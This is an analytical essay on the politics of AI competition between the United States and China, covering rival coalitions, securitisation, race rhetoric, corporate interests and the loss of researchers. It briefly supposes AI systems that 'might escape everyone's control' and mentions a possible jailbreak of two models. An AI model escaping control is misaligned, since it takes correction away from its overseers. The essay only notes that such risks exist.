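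China proposed its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories reportedly include Brazil, Indonesia, Senegal and South Africa, as well as Russia (dwealth.news' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* gives a longer list). The Express Tribune's *The race to rule AI* says the organisation attracts developing countries because it offers them technology, training and a say in decisions without having to choose sides.

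A seat in the organisation includes countries more than simply receiving benefits would, but it is worth little if members can't influence what the host does. There is no sign that the organisation will inspect Chinese laboratories or examine how Chinese police use AI, and Beijing would be unlikely to let a country such as Senegal do either. The organisation also gives Chinese citizens no say.

Neither bloc can yet claim to speak for the world. Pax Silica had 25 signatories in August, and China's organisation had 29 founders. By those counts, at least 139 of the United Nations' 193 members belonged to neither.

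UN-based verification would have the strongest claim to decide for everyone, but it is the least likely of these alternatives to exist soon. In the meantime, the coalition could improve its own claim by accepting the same inspections it wants for China and letting countries outside it help write the tests.

### Whether the democracies' own citizens have agreed

A coalition of democracies would presumably claim the consent of its members' voters. This claim is fairly convincing for chip controls, since Congress passed the law behind the American controls in 2018, with support from both parties, and can change it. The claim is weaker for the coalition itself. The Pax Silica declaration isn't binding, so the governments that signed it didn't need their parliaments' approval.

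A real mutual defence pact would probably have to go to the US Senate as a treaty. The North Atlantic Treaty did in 1949, and the Senate approved it by 82 votes to 13 after a long public debate. A similar debate on AI would force supporters to explain the risks. Voters can want protection from China without agreeing to a hurried attempt to build systems that might escape everyone's control.

Amodei agrees that "society must have a say" and hopes a slower pace would leave time for public discussion. But so far a company has written much of the plan. Karpf thinks people should take Amodei's warnings seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that wants America to beat China, called it undemocratic to treat Anthropic's interests as the nation's. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the plan, which makes that complaint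 harder to dismiss.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposes giving the decision to a citizens' assembly of ordinary people. The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of governments and AI laboratories. If organisers drew 1,000 members at random from the world's population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States.

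Organisers tried something similar on a small scale in 2021, when 100 people chosen by lottery discussed climate change before the UN summit in Glasgow. Governments were free to ignore them, and an assembly on AI would have the same weakness. Its Chinese members would also need protection from their own government before anyone could be sure they were saying what they thought.

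## Objections to framing AI as a contest between nations

Opposing a government is different from wanting one's own country to win. Someone could object to AI-powered repression in Xinjiang and object just as strongly if it happened in Texas. In his 1945 essay *Notes on Nationalism*, George Orwell wrote that nationalists judge an action by who did it. He also thought people could feel this kind of loyalty to a bloc or an ideology, so supporters of a coalition of democracies could be nationalists in his sense.

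Amodei does fairly well by Orwell's test. He wants to ban mass surveillance in the United States as well as prevent it in China, and Anthropic lost government business by refusing to support it. But it's hard to keep the two attitudes apart. Chhabra told the Senate that AI companies have a responsibility to "put America's national security first", which doesn't follow from opposing repression. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, noticed a smaller slip. Amodei's essays usually name the Communist Party as the danger, but he spoke of the Chinese in general when he told CBS News that the two countries could probably agree to ban the use of AI for biological terrorism: "Even the Chinese don't want that".

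### Whether the argument is securitisation

Critics have applied the term "securitisation" to Aschenbrenner. It comes from the work of Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, whose *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998) describes a "securitising move", in which a speaker claims that something people value won't survive without urgent action and asks for measures that normal politics wouldn't allow. The move succeeds only if the audience accepts it. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, Congress passed the Patriot Act in under seven weeks, and the NSA later relied on that law to collect Americans' phone records.

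Securitisation theory is about how people talk about threats, and a threat can be securitised whether or not it is real. Proponents of a coalition could therefore accept the label and still be right about China. But Buzan and his co-authors usually preferred to handle problems through ordinary politics, because the people in charge are difficult to question in an emergency.

The repression argument includes a claim about survival. Aschenbrenner wrote that the free world's survival was at stake, and Amodei wrote of an "existential imperative" to stop the CCP from taking the lead. The proposed measures fit the definition less well. Aschenbrenner's secret government project would be extraordinary in peacetime, but Amodei mostly asks Congress to pass laws, and Congress can repeal the chip controls. The audience has accepted only part of the argument. Trump agrees that America must win, but he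 has let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China.

Amodei has made a securitising move but mostly asked for ordinary remedies. Officials who believe him will choose their own remedies. According to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign users' access to two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently because of a possible jailbreak. The order came a day after Amodei published his policy essay, though nothing suggests that the essay caused it. It also applied to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so it made no distinction between a Chinese dissident in California and a party official in Beijing. The company couldn't easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

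Talk of a contest can also make critics at home look disloyal. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials, and the head of a lobbying group said that lawmakers who wanted more regulation were falling for Chinese propaganda.

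### Whether talk of a race creates one

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2017), the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of an actual race from those of the race narrative. They argued that the narrative could be harmful by itself, because people who believe they are in a race have a reason to neglect safety and resist rules. A rival who hears the narrative may also start to race. They wanted researchers to look for other ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

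American fear of a "missile gap" in the late 1950s contributed to an arms race, even though the Soviet Union was not ahead. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960, but in September 1961 American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers for long-range missiles. The United States built about 1,000 missiles anyway, and by 1972 the Soviet Union had built, or was building, about 1,600 launchers. Soviet leaders also had other reasons to build missiles, including their retreat over Cuba in 1962.

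Satellites could count missile launchers, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is much harder to count and that nobody measures its capabilities very precisely. Governments may therefore rely more on what their rivals say, which would make careless language more dangerous than it was in 1961.

In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*. The fiction is that the United States and China are both racing towards a decisive advantage in AI. He disputes that the Chinese government is trying to get there first, though he accepts that such an advantage is possible. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes him as saying it is plausible that AI will one day let the leader consolidate its advantage indefinitely.

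He and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, set out the evidence in The Wire China in September 2025. They found no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project. Most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the leadership hadn't made it a national goal. The government was mainly trying to get businesses to use AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

Later evidence is mostly similar. Transformer reports that the main Chinese plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan released in March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also hasn't gathered the country's computing power in one place, as a national project to build AGI would probably require. In October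 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought China did not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence, but that the United States could provoke it into doing so.

A published plan wouldn't mention a secret project. The American government kept the Manhattan Project secret until it bombed Hiroshima. But a secret Chinese project would need a great many chips, and Chinese companies have been complaining that they don't have enough. Some of those companies have ambitions that aren't in the government's plans. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions to a general lack of interest in AGI. If either built AGI, the government could take it over.

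If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, American companies could delay by longer than their current lead and still stay ahead, and the case for hurrying would be much weaker. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of refusing to consider evidence that contradicts its beliefs about this contest. But the fear of repression doesn't depend on a race. A government that treats AI like electricity will want every ministry to use it, including the one that runs the police. China's emphasis on using AI widely could even make repression more likely than a secret superintelligence project would.

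It is also difficult to show that American rhetoric about an AI race has changed what China does. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published a plan that opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. Liu Shengyu, the DeepSeek researcher who distrusts Anthropic, wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race" (in Zhang's translation), but he was explaining why he couldn't stop working while other AI companies continued. Export controls have probably influenced Beijing more than any American essay, and they arrived with the rhetoric, so the two effects are hard to separate.

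### Good nations and bad ones

Nathan J. Robinson objects in Current Affairs that Amodei divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. He cites American aggression, including the invasion of Vietnam, the overthrow of foreign governments and the wars after 2001. He adds that the Trump administration has recently seized the president of Venezuela and threatened to take Greenland by force. He also dislikes the word "entente" because it recalls the alliances that turned a local crisis into the First World War.

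The list is good evidence that voters don't reliably stop their governments from attacking other countries, but weaker evidence that China would be more restrained with the same power. China invaded Vietnam in 1979, has built military bases on disputed reefs in the South China Sea, and says it may use force against Taiwan. Robinson also calls China "a far more rational and trustworthy actor" than the United States, which is another ranking of whole countries by character.

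A better criticism is that an argument about repression leaves out what democracies do to foreigners. The researchers at Fudan University noticed that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only inside the United States, and argued that a policy meant to protect humanity would ban them everywhere. Shultz reports that in June Amodei said he didn't know whether Claude had played any part in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren. If an American weapon killed them with an AI system's help, that wouldn't be repression by any usual definition, and people who measured the danger of AI only by how governments treat their own citizens would miss it.

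Amodei could answer that armies need weapons to defend their countries, while police forces don't need drone swarms. He also wants courts, laws and senior officers to govern autonomous weapons used abroad. But these would all be American, and the people most at risk from the weapons would have no influence over them.

Proponents also answer the charge of nationalism by saying that they are worried about the Chinese people, who Amodei writes are the most likely to suffer from the CCP's use of AI. Robinson quotes this as a reason for Americans to feel less threatened. It is, but it is a reason to care less only if repression matters less when it happens to foreigners, and that view would be closer to nationalism than Amodei's. The proponents' reply would be more convincing if the coalition's plans did more for people in China, since chip controls and a military lead mostly protect people elsewhere.

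### Who profits from talk of a race

American technology companies have used fear of China to ask for much of what they want. Transformer traces the practice back to 2017, when, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim about China was just a sales pitch. The table lists later examples.

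| Who | Year | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 2018 | Freedom to develop facial recognition |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | 2024 | Defeat of a California bill on AI safety |
| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | 2025 | Fewer state laws on AI |
| OpenAI | 2025 | Looser copyright rules and faster construction of data centres |
| Nvidia | 2025 | Freedom to sell its chips abroad |
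| Anthropic | 2026 | Tighter limits on selling chips to China |

The California bill, SB 1047, would have made companies test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but his main objection was that it covered only the largest models, so the warning about China may not have decided the matter. OpenAI's submission on the White House plan mentions China more than 30 times and in connection with every proposal.

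Nvidia and Anthropic both say they want America to win, yet Nvidia wants to sell more chips abroad and Anthropic wants to keep them from China. Each recommends the policy that would help its own business. Framing AI as a race therefore provides very little guidance on what the United States should do, and companies can easily use it to argue for the policies they prefer.

The Fudan researchers, Yao Xu and Guo Borui, think that Amodei's warnings helped Anthropic look responsible to investors before it sold shares to the public, and that his emphasis on democracies was partly meant to repair relations with the Trump administration. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, made a similar point in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). He argued that if people believe AI will decide the fate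 of nations, an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its value rises.

Yao and Guo also argue that compulsory safety tests would burden start-ups, universities and open-source developers, while Anthropic already pays for such tests. But according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules Anthropic proposed would cover only developers that use more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Hardly any university or start-up would meet these thresholds, so the cost would fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors.

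Anthropic's defenders can point to this proposal as evidence that the company wants the government to regulate it too. Under it, a federal agency could block Anthropic's models. The company would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system for rating and assigning evaluators would keep it from choosing a lenient one. Anthropic also backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that require companies to be more open about risks. Companies that cite China to argue against all regulation don't usually support such rules.

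Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but thinks he supports only the kind of regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage. He particularly doubts the evaluators Amodei offered in September to let into the company. He thinks that if they earned a fifth of what the staff around them did, they would soon apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The June proposal would deal with some of this only if Congress made it law, and until then Anthropic can withdraw its offer.

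The AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, argues that even sincere warnings that AI could destroy the world help AI companies, because they make the technology sound immensely powerful. This attracts investors and strengthens the idea that China must not have it. The institute compares this to the 1980s, when fear of Japan helped persuade the American government to spend about a billion dollars on an AI programme that failed. It also argued in 2025 that claims about coming superintelligence hid how shallow the existing models were. That claim is harder to defend now that models can find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software.

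A claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it, but it makes sense to look for evidence from people who have less to gain. Economists with no stake in Anthropic have supplied some evidence that China uses AI against protesters. The argument that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the world comes much more from companies and officials who benefit if people believe it.

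The critics have interests as well. Fudan is a Chinese state university, and Chinese AI companies would gain if Washington dropped its controls. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, has close links to Anthropic. That connection makes the article more credible, because it criticises arguments that Anthropic has promoted.

### Whose help the language could cost

Yao Shunyu, a physicist from China who worked on Claude, left Anthropic in September 2025 after less than a year and joined Google DeepMind. He wrote in a blog post that Anthropic's "anti-China statements" accounted for about 40% of his decision to leave, though he believed most of his colleagues there also disagreed with them.

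One resignation proves little, especially when other reasons accounted for 60% of the decision. But American laboratories depend heavily on researchers like Yao. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers appeared at a leading AI conference in 2022. Among the top researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. A coalition that drove away many of these Chinese-educated researchers would lose part of its lead, and some of them might return to China.

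The United States has made this mistake before. Qian Xuesen, who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a Communist. He spent five years under partial house arrest before the government let him leave for China, where he led its missile development.

Anthropic announced its ban on Chinese-controlled companies in the same month that Yao left. The company can defend the ban without appealing to nationality, since Chinese law can force companies based in China to help the intelligence services. But the ban excludes a Chinese textbook company whatever its owners think of the party, while a Chinese exile's business in London can still buy Claude. Science and Technology Daily (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, put the cost to Anthropic at hundreds of millions and argued that America's closed models would slow its innovation.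 Z.ai, the company behind GLM-5.3, quickly offered free use of its models to customers who had lost Claude. So the ban kept a good model from some Chinese companies and helped a competitor of Anthropic gain customers.

China's state-run newspaper Global Times called the September 2026 essay a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power.

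Chinese newspapers would probably have attacked any proposal to cut off the country's chip supply, however politely Amodei had phrased it. Within two weeks of the essay, Trump and Xi had agreed to an alert channel and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, even though Bessent had been talking about beating China that same month. The head of China's Ministry of State Security had also recently called for a system to manage AI's security risks. Harsh language evidently didn't stop the two governments from discussing a danger that worried both. It may still make them less willing to accept inspections, which would require much more trust than an alert channel.

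Lorenzo Falcucci, the policy adviser who wrote to The Straits Times, worried more about voters in democracies. He cited an unnamed study that found that describing a rival negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat. He acknowledged that the study was about the public, not the leaders who would negotiate.

In an experiment published in 2013, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked people in Britain and the United States whether their country should attack another country's nuclear sites to stop it from building a bomb. Some people read that the other country was a democracy and others that it wasn't, with all other details the same. Support for an attack was about 13 percentage points higher in Britain, and 11 points higher in the United States, when the other country was not a democracy. This was partly because people found non-democracies more threatening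 and partly because they had fewer moral objections to attacking them.

Amodei is right that China is an autocracy. But the experiment suggests that emphasising this may increase support for using force, a step far beyond the chip controls, crackdown on unauthorised distillation and stronger company security that his September essay called for. Emphasising it may also reduce support for the agreement with Beijing that he says he wants.

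Proponents reply that they are careful to criticise the ruling party and not the Chinese people. The distinction is worth making, since someone who wants the party to lose power may still wish China well, but it is much harder to maintain in policy. According to People's Daily Online, Amodei predicted that his measures would "slow China's progress" for three to five years. They would slow hospitals and universities as well as the police. A student in Shanghai who can't use Claude, and whose university can't buy the best chips, has little reason to notice that the criticism in the essay was aimed only at the party.

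Falcucci doesn't think Amodei is necessarily wrong about the threat, and he accepts that the export controls may be sound. He would rather begin with what the United States and China both stand to lose, as American and Soviet negotiators did when they first limited nuclear missiles. But Amodei's essay has to address readers in both capitals, and Falcucci's approach would probably work better in Beijing but might work worse in Washington, where Amodei needs Congress to keep the chip controls.
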